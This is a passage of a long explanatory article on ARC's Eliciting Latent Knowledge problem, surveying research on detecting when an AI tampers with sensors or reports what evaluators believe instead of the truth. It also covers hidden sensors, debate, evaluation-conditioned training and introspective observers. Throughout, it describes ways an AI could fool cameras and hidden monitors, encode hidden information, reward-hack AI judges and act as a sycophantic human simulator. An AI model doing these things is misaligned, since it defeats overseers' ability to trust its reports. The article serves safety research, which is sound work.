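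To compute the probability that an object is in a certain place, the direct translator needs an exact definition of the pattern of cells the object's name refers to. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator needs only the block counts and people's own beliefs about how objects behave.

The dictionary entry for an object of five cells is short. An object of 100,000 cells would need an entry describing all 100,000, though people might still know it as "the big one that moves diagonally". If objects are large enough, the dictionary becomes more complicated than the whole human model. A training process biased toward simple reporters would then produce the human simulator, even though a well-defined honest mapping exists.

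Outside such toy worlds, nobody can say exactly what the honest mapping is. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor's net and the human net both predict well because they correspond to reality in some way. A translator would map the predictor's variables to reality, then reality to the human variables. But they admit that they can't specify these two functions precisely, or even say why they should exist, so they restrict the problem to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether somebody has swapped the diamond.

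People could try to close the gap by learning the AI's concepts, perhaps with help from other AI systems. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* therefore focuses on what people still don't understand after using up a limited budget for such help. It also asks researchers to assume that tampering may be impossible to reveal once it has happened, for example because a convincing simulation has replaced everything the cameras show. They must also assume that undetectable tampering may have nothing in common, as far as people can tell, with the clumsy tampering in the training data. If so, a reporter could learn to recognize every clumsy attempt without learning anything useful about the undetectable ones.

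Researchers had been working on this mapping for years. The earliest account known to Christiano and colleagues is the paper *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, and they give much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider their problem essentially equivalent to what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem, finding what in the environment, or in another model of the world, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model. They describe their contribution as a more precise statement of the difficulty and a set of possible approaches.

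### Designing for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which this method produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder can reply that such a world makes no sense, or that the method would work there after all. If neither reply succeeds, the builder needs a new method. The plan of training on easy cases failed because it could produce a human simulator. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that overcame all the known counterexamples.

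Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks don't reason with Bayes nets, but they want a method that works however the predictor reasons, including this way. They also expect realistic predictors to do something similar at least some of the time, and they see no reason why messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to train. Messier reasoning might let a method work at larger scales before it fails. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that fails for Bayes nets with more than a billion parameters might work for real networks with up to a trillion. They tried several other simple models of reasoning and found similar counterexamples.

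This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the choice of Bayes nets created the problem, but it gives little evidence of how likely training is to produce a human simulator in practice. A more serious objection builds on that gap. In a review posted under ARC's announcement of the report, a participant in the prize contest questioned whether a single counterexample should be enough to defeat a proposal. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk, so that a method might earn credit for making a direct translator 2% more likely. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if very capable AI were two years away and the problem was still unsolved.

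In an emergency, *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. But the report aims not to depend on this, out of concern that methods which rely on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI overtakes us, with little warning and no time to develop others. Christiano's *My research methodology* concedes that a method that works in the worst case may be impossible. He thinks looking for one could still be easier than studying typical cases, since it often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice.

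Experiments can't easily settle the disagreement. ARC suggests several toy versions of ELK, including a grid world where a robber tries to push a diamond away while cameras and a pressure plate monitor it. It expects ordinary training to solve them, because in such simple worlds a human simulator has little reason to be easier to learn than a direct translator. We would therefore learn little from success there about predictors with far more complicated concepts, since we'd expect that success whether or not the hard cases ever arise.

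In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals by then, which include automatically finding explanations for how trained networks behave. He thinks existing methods will more likely than not remain workable in principle, but considers it fairly likely that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent an AI takeover. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why they became skeptical of the agenda after working on it for more than a year.

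## Would more sensors or better-informed judges be enough?

Developers who can't extract what a predictor has learned can still gather more evidence themselves. The vault's owner could install microphones, a scale under the pedestal and cameras that film each other. She could keep some of these secret from the AI, pay people to study the forecasts closely, and send an inspector to look at the diamond. Each precaution makes the diamond's presence harder to fake. These precautions may be enough for many systems, because an AI that can't fool a scale and a camera at the same time has to protect the diamond to get a good score.

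Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable AI may find plans that fool every sensor, and they want methods that work even then. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. The AI could subvert inspectors too, in the worst case by incapacitating them and writing their reports itself.

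### Six sensors and one recorder

Suppose a thief's trick fools any given sensor one time in ten (all numbers here are invented). If the owner has six sensors that fail independently, the trick fools all six one time in a million. But if they all feed a single recorder, and the thief can corrupt it 5% of the time, the risk never falls below 5%, however many sensors she buys. Once she has a few sensors, she would do better to spend her money on a tamper-resistant recorder, which the thief might corrupt only 0.1% of the time.

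| Sensors | Chance of a clean record after a theft, ordinary recorder | Tamper-proof recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 5.0001% | 0.1001% |

Tamper-proof hardware, like signed footage, doesn't protect against a staged scene. A commenter on John Wentworth's forum post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that a screen some distance away can fool two cameras that nobody has touched. Another adds that extra cameras make staging more attractive. If there is one camera, a thief may find it easiest to tamper with it, but if there is a grid of them, it is probably easier to bring a fake diamond. The same staged scene can therefore fool six cameras, even if each has its own recorder. A camera, a scale and a thermal probe have fewer weaknesses in common.

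The one-in-a-million figure also applies only if nobody is searching for an exception, and a planner that examines millions of plans may well find one.

### Sensors that the AI isn't scored on

Secret sensors could help train a reporter as well as catch thieves. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano considers John Maxwell's proposal to hold out some of the sensors. The developers never train the predictor to predict these sensors' readings, but they show the readings to the people who label the reporter's training cases. A labeler might then notice tampering that the ordinary footage conceals. Training would penalize a reporter that got such a case wrong because it judged only by the ordinary footage.

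Christiano's counterexample is a reporter that predicts the readings of every sensor, including the held-out ones, and gives the answer a person would reach from them all. This is a human simulator with more evidence, and it would match the labels as well as an honest reporter. The AI might detect the extra sensors, or infer where they are from information about the developers. The inference doesn't have to be correct, because the AI can simulate a person who sees the readings of any sensor that might exist.

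Maxwell replied that developers control the training data. If they collect it all before they install a sensor, and leave out any hints about their plans, the AI is unlikely to take that particular sensor into account. This seems reasonable for one hidden scale, but it seems harder to maintain if the AI runs the building for years and keeps learning.

In Wentworth's proposal, which doesn't use a reporter, a predictor forecasts every sensor, but the planner's score depends on only some of them. Before the AI carries out a plan, the overseers compare the forecasts for the scored and unscored sensors. If the scored camera will show a diamond and the unscored one an empty pedestal, they know something is wrong. The planner gains nothing by fooling the unscored camera, so it won't do it if that takes any effort it could use elsewhere. This is a good reply to the worry that a planner will find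 and fool every hidden sensor, but a plan could still fool the unscored camera by accident, as one that used a screen or a glass copy of the diamond would.

An outside thief is a harder problem, because a thief wants to fool every sensor, scored or not. Wentworth thinks the outcome depends on what the thief knows. If the diamond has a tiny flaw the thief doesn't know about, the fake will lack it, and the overseers can spot the difference by comparing earlier and later footage. A thief who can study the real diamond could make every reading match those of an honest success. The plans would still differ, so Wentworth expects a solution exists in principle, but he doesn't have one. If the thief can also run the predictor, they can look at its forecast and then do something else, and in that case there may be no solution.

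Hidden sensors also lose some of their value each time developers act on them. Suppose developers think their training approach is as likely to be sound as unsound. With a sound approach, 89% of the systems they train are honest, 10% fool only the scored sensors, and 1% fool all of them. With an unsound approach, these figures are 2%, 90% and 8%. If the first system they train shows no mismatch between the scored and hidden sensors, there is a 91% chance that it is honest. If three systems show a mismatch and the fourth doesn't, the chance that the fourth is honest is only 21%, because the three failures suggest that the approach is unsound. Adjusting the system after each failure could make matters worse by selecting for fakes that fool the hidden sensors too. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested keeping further sets of hidden sensors in reserve. Another thought that a safety team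 should treat the comparison as a last line of defense and start again with a better plan if it ever raised an alarm.

Software developers use something like held-out sensors when they test a program in ways its author hasn't seen. *EvilGenie* withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. On problems with clear rules, no program that merely stored the expected answers passed the hidden tests. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every test, visible and hidden, with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

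*SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests that check each feature of a program separately and hidden tests that combine features as a real user would. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The gap between the agents' pass rates on the two sets of tests grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Hidden tests are therefore most informative on large projects, which are also the hardest for people to review by hand.

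### Asking for one more experiment

The owner could ask an AI what additional sensors would have shown, instead of installing them. Christiano considers a model that takes a description of any sensor and predicts its readings. Its training data would come only from sensors that people had built, so nobody could be sure what it would predict for a sensor it could identify as hypothetical. Even an accurate prediction might not help, because if the vault's AI tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with this one too, and the correct prediction would be a reassuring reading.

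She could also ask an AI to design an experiment that would reveal any tampering. But an experiment that makes an untouched room look suspicious is itself a kind of tampering, and an AI might be able to design one for any room. The owner could try to exclude such experiments by counting only short ones, but Christiano shows how this could fail. Suppose that after an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering with a room, it takes *N* steps to reveal the truth. After 2,100 steps of tampering, revealing it takes 200 steps. Making an untouched room look suspicious takes little more than 100, so by this measure the untouched room looks more suspicious.

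Christiano says he is describing possible failures, not probable ones. The counterexamples show that extra sensors and experiments aren't guaranteed to work, but that isn't a reason to leave the sensors out.

### Three ways to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues apply the same worst-case standard to the people who label a reporter's training cases. They describe three ways to obtain labels that a human simulator would get wrong.

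A trusted human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened, since the operator knows what they did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer has time to check only three, chosen at random. The observer will miss the tampering 97% of the time, and a reporter that imitates the observer will then give the wrong answer.

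This defeats a reporter that reasons like an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons like an extremely thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. The second reporter's answers match every label the operator provides, but it fails when the AI finds a weakness that no person could have thought of, such as one that uses an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

**AI assistants that improve people's understanding.** People could use AI systems to learn about transistors until they understood this trick too. Amplification and debate are two of the best-known ways to get reliable help from such systems. In amplification, people and AI assistants repeatedly split a difficult question into easier ones until a person can check the smallest pieces directly. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers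 and a judge picks the winner, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are capable and honest. With their help, an operator could carry out and correctly label tricks that unaided people would never understand. In the counterexample, the predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors and doesn't require anyone to understand the result. An AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation to train than one that only predicts its shape. If explaining everything the predictor has learned takes much more computation than training it did, people will have only a partial explanation, and the vault's AI can exploit whatever is missing.

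**Adopting the best available model of the world.** A proposal called imitative generalization avoids this drawback by replacing research with a search. The search is for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People then adopt the new picture and use it to label the cases, so they could in principle understand as much as gradient descent can find.

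The counterexample here is an ontology mismatch. The model of the world that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe. People might eventually recognize ordinary objects in the code, perhaps within a few years, but nobody has described how they would check that they had identified those objects correctly.

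In all three counterexamples, the AI uses knowledge that people, even with the help available to them, can't get or can't connect to anything they care about. If an AI could exploit only the 100 known weaknesses, developers might need only the operator's labels. Experiments can measure how well people and their assistants keep up with a particular AI.

### Do assistants help people catch mistakes?

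The main difficulty in these experiments is that people tend to accept what the AI tells them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question a language model that was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers beforehand didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, though it did help when the model was wrong.

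Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They found that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found the same tendency with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. An overseer who has to catch bad plans needs help mainly when the AI's answer is wrong.

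Xu and colleagues also tried something close to amplification, in which the model split each question into parts and passed the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none of them was to check whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously. The model's stated confidence did not predict its accuracy on these tests, so nobody could use it to decide which cases needed a human. People were slightly more accurate than the model on one of the three tests, though, and were better at noticing attempts at social manipulation.

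Assistance works better when it gives people evidence instead of conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Using people's judgments for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%, and letting those people see the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Once participants were more practiced, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their overall accuracy.

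The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and made sure about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, didn't help. The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from combining several judges' votes, with more weight on confident ones.

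These are substantial gains for people who were often misinformed, but a panel that is wrong a third of the time can't certify that a plan is safe. Selecting the most confident judgments helps only somewhat, since judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

### Debate in front of an AI judge

People are too slow to judge most of what AI systems do, so developers often use a weaker AI as the judge. Whether debate helps such a judge seems to depend on the models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. AI judges can be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19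 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted bad solutions, the kind of mistake that produces false passes, less often by 7 to 10 percentage points.

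Debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing bad solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a judge. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough.

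Adding more AI judges doesn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues put seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and let them discuss each debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the correct answer. Whatever misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the other copies.

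Judging is harder when another model trains against the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the number of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed up for many more training steps and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

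Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, including correct ones. In a catastrophe criterion, a critic like this would cause false alarms instead of false passes, and developers would soon ignore it. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this behavior, but they can also keep the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably end with a player exploiting the judge.

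## Can a model be trained to report tampering honestly?

Better evidence and better-informed judges improve the answers that developers use to train a reporter. Each improvement rules out some dishonest reporters, but Christiano and colleagues could always describe another that matches the training answers as well as the direct translator does. Training on the answers alone then does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

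### Five penalties

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a property of the reporter, other than its answers, that would reveal that it is a human simulator. Training would minimize the reporter's errors plus a penalty for having that property. If the labels are perfect, training would select the reporter with the smaller penalty.

Penalizing complexity is an obvious way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but it backfires when the translator is the more complex of the two. The simulator has to contain everything people believe about how the world works, while the translator needs only a dictionary entry for each concept in the question. Developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, so that the translator needs very few entries. But as in the Game of Life example, the dictionary can become more complicated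 than the whole human model.

Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness. The penalty is meant to favor the translator, which looks up a conclusion the predictor has already reached, over the simulator, which has to reason its way from the video to a conclusion. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, a lookup may mean combining a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because some inferences are so hard that reusing the predictor's work would save an enormous amount of time. The training questions would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the translator. An encrypted message wouldn't work, for example, because neither reporter could decipher it. They couldn't rule out that somebody could assemble such a set of questions.

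Developers could also penalize a reporter for how much the predictor has to calculate before the reporter can answer. This would penalize the simulator more than the translator, because the simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor calculates last. Suppose a robber puts a picture of the room in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later tears. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that there is a theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the picture tears.

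A more careful robber defeats this penalty. He first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but he may still steal it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter would often finish before the translator, and it would be wrong whenever the robber stole the diamond.

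A translator also works with only one predictor. For example, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which means something only in that network. A simulator works with any predictor that produces video in the same format, so developers could penalize a reporter for working with many predictors. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. A penalty on complexity might catch this if the predictor is hard to describe, but not if it is something like a simulation of physics, in which a vast number of atoms all follow the same few laws.

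Finally, developers could compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two plans and their footage are almost identical, but people can detect the tampering in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, and the difference would look suspicious. But a dishonest reporter might keep its answers consistent across cases, and with a complicated enough predictor this could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check may give the translator a large advantage.

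The penalties are harder to defeat when used together, because to defeat them all a single predictor must be too large to translate with little computation, simple to describe, and easy to tell consistent false stories about. By the end of their report, Christiano and colleagues no longer thought it clear that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical ones.

### What 197 proposals produced

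According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC's contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which together included about 90% of the entries. Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

About half the winners proposed making the reporter useful to another AI. This second model would see only the reporter's answers and would have to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help it, because they contain information that isn't in the video. But a dishonest reporter could pass the same information in code, such as through its choice of words. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter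 could still hide its code in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Sam Marks won a prize for an idea about continuity. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, raising a screen in front of the camera each time. This takes one second in the first robbery, half a second in the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. What happens to the diamond hardly changes from one robbery to the next, so a translator's answers hardly change either. A human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe" at the first robbery where the camera doesn't catch the screen going up.

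Developers could penalize sudden flips, but they would need to measure how much the world has changed between two cases. The natural measure is the change in the predictor's internal state, but this can be misleading. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list, but the new list may describe a completely different world.

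Other winners wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and update the reporter as the predictor grew. An honest reporter would need only a small change at each update, while switching to a human simulator would take a large one. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems made honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of making predictions. An honest reporter would then have to learn to translate the new part from scratch, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The resulting reporter would be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

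ARC also awarded prizes for proposals to limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read, to compress that state, and to test how the reporter's answers change when somebody edits the state. In many of its replies, ARC assumes that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating honestly. Nobody has established how often this holds in real networks.

### Two goals with the same training score

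The theorem about perfect feedback, which Friedl proved in June 2026 with Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens, doesn't depend on which reporter is simpler. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are like the Bayes nets described earlier but with three kinds of variables: events in the world, the agent's decisions, and the score the agent receives. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent can observe when it decides.

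In one of the paper's examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct. It scores 1 if its answer matches a human engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't, so whether the code works affects the score only through that verdict.

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual state of the world. It is *honest* if it gives the state that is most likely under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent can observe. Friedl et al. illustrate the difference with a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee believes them, his call is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen take bribes is also honest.

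If an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are the same as the true ones. Developers who can recognize true answers can then reward honesty by rewarding truth. The difficulty arises when the evaluator misjudges which answers are true.

One theorem covers the evaluator's mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer mislabels a random 5% of programs, the mistakes aren't learnable, because the agent can't predict which programs are affected and the truth is still its best guess about every label. If the engineer approves 80% of programs that contain a particular memory bug, the mistakes are learnable, because an agent that recognizes the bug scores 0.8 on average by calling these programs correct and only 0.2 by calling them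 buggy. The paper calls an agent *robustly capable* if it gets the highest expected score in every variation of the environment under consideration. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, because doing so earns the highest score.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code that somebody has deliberately filled with subtle faults. The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator would say. The same answers achieve both goals throughout training, so an agent that has the second goal and understands the world perfectly gets a perfect training score. On the faulty code, the agent still says what the evaluator would say, and calls the code correct. If a training method might produce any agent with a perfect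 training score, it might produce this one.

The proof shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It applies to training methods that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, the method could produce any of them. Accepting this condition means accepting most of the conclusion. The proof adds that the agents with perfect scores include a fully capable simulator.

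A feedback-based method that depends only on the agent's behavior need not be indifferent, although the paper's abstract describes the theorem as covering all such methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, so training could favor honesty if honesty is simpler. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal state, or penalties that fall more heavily on simulators.

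Friedl et al. also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, and they count the agent's single best guess as its honest answer. By that definition, an agent that thinks there is a 40% chance of tampering is honest when it answers "no tampering", even though the vault's overseers would want to know about the 40%. The theorem about learnable mistakes further assumes that the agent's answer affects only its score, so it doesn't cover cases where the answer changes the engineer's mind.

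Real models don't always copy the errors in their training labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels corrected some of the errors. A model that does this isn't robustly capable in the theorem's sense, since the corrections lower its training score. But the strong models still copied other errors, and systematic errors seem especially hard to avoid.

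### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training targets these systematic errors. Developers attach a description of the evaluator, including its flaws, to every training example. When they deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

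Harris, Corra, Chaudhury and Hao proposed the method in August 2026 and tried it on political writing. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labeled each response with its viewpoint. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training.

In their other experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model had to judge whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%, meaning the evaluator gave no credit for flattery.

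In both experiments, they compared the method with training that used no labels and training that used randomly shuffled labels:

| | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: even-handedness | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Addition: false-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Addition: accuracy | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

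The shuffled labels didn't help, so the improvement came from the content of the correct labels, not from the extra text. But in the political experiment, the labels undid only about half the damage from the biased training data. Closely related Claude models wrote the training responses and graded the results, which may have inflated the improvement. In the addition experiment, six of the nine training runs learned to follow the labels, and the other three remained sycophantic.

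The addition task was also an easy test of whether the model could extend a pattern. Under the stricter evaluators, those with *s* below 1, training already rewarded the model for honestly rejecting wrong answers. The task also required no knowledge that people lack.

The Alignment Research Center had rejected a similar proposal in its contest. Developers would train a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, tag each answer with the judge's number, and then ask for the answer of a judge far beyond the end of the series. ARC objected that the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model how people produced it, so the model could behave unreliably when given a number that could never have occurred. In the vault, none of the evaluators who labeled examples could detect all tampering. Given a description of an evaluator who can, a model might answer as people would if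 they wrongly believed that they could detect it all.

### From easy cases to hard ones

A simpler approach is to train on easy questions with reliable answers and hope that truthfulness carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this approach alongside methods that use no human labels. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, with prompts and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. They covered conditions that earlier tests had mostly avoided but that are likely in real use.

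The methods tended to follow whatever feature of the text was most prominent to the model, whether or not it was truth. In one test, they had to pick the correct solution to a math problem. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, even though the character was no more likely to be right than wrong. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, they had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's results matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. A reporter that learned to follow an onlooker's opinion would be close to a human simulator.

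Most methods also did badly at recognizing malicious computer commands when at least 99% of their training examples were safe, as they would be if tampering were rare. Training on easy questions did best here. A classifier trained only to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5.

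Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, which might do better. Their main worry is that these methods can fail without anyone noticing. The methods would be most useful where people don't know the right answers, but in those cases nobody can tell whether a method is tracking the truth or something else.

### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Developers can check more answers if the questions are about the model's own behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares a network with an AI assistant (Qwen3.6-27B) and answers questions about it. In some training examples, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behavior. In others, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do, and the researchers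 checked its predictions by running the assistant.

They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehavior its training hadn't covered, such as the assistant claiming to have run code it never ran, or changing a moral judgment to please the user.

| Source of the verdict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
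| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data, but without sharing the assistant's network, averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. Sharing the network therefore seems to give the observer useful information. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. After that training, asking the assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, though the researchers don't know exactly why.

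These are encouraging results for one model on a few tests, one of which had only 40 examples. An AUROC of 0.907 means that in about one comparison in eleven, the innocent transcript looks worse than the guilty one. People could also establish the answers to the test questions independently, so the experiments show that accuracy on one set of checkable questions can carry over to another, but not that it extends to tampering nobody can detect. The researchers acknowledge that the observer may only have become good at predicting the assistant's behavior. They also advise against rewarding the assistant according to the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade them. Developers could still use an observer to filter plans or test a finished system.

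*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method that trains an "honest persona" to review the main model's work. Most of its measurements concern reward hacking and come from a single Anthropic test model. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review but then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict. This is a serious weakness for a catastrophe criterion, which would probably use the verdict. People could also jailbreak the persona by targeting it directly.

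### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

If a reporter says there was tampering and explains where to look, people can sometimes confirm it, but they can't confirm a report that there was none, because they might have missed it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how the same imbalance affects reinforcement learning in programming, where a test can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct.

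The models judged short Python functions, half of them faulty. Answering "correct" always earned *b* points. Answering "buggy" earned *r* points if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed, and nothing otherwise. On a faulty function, falsely answering "correct" therefore earned *b* for certain, while looking for the bug earned *r* with probability *p*. Honesty earned more on average if *pr* was greater than *b*. Before this training, one model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b* for honesty to earn it more.

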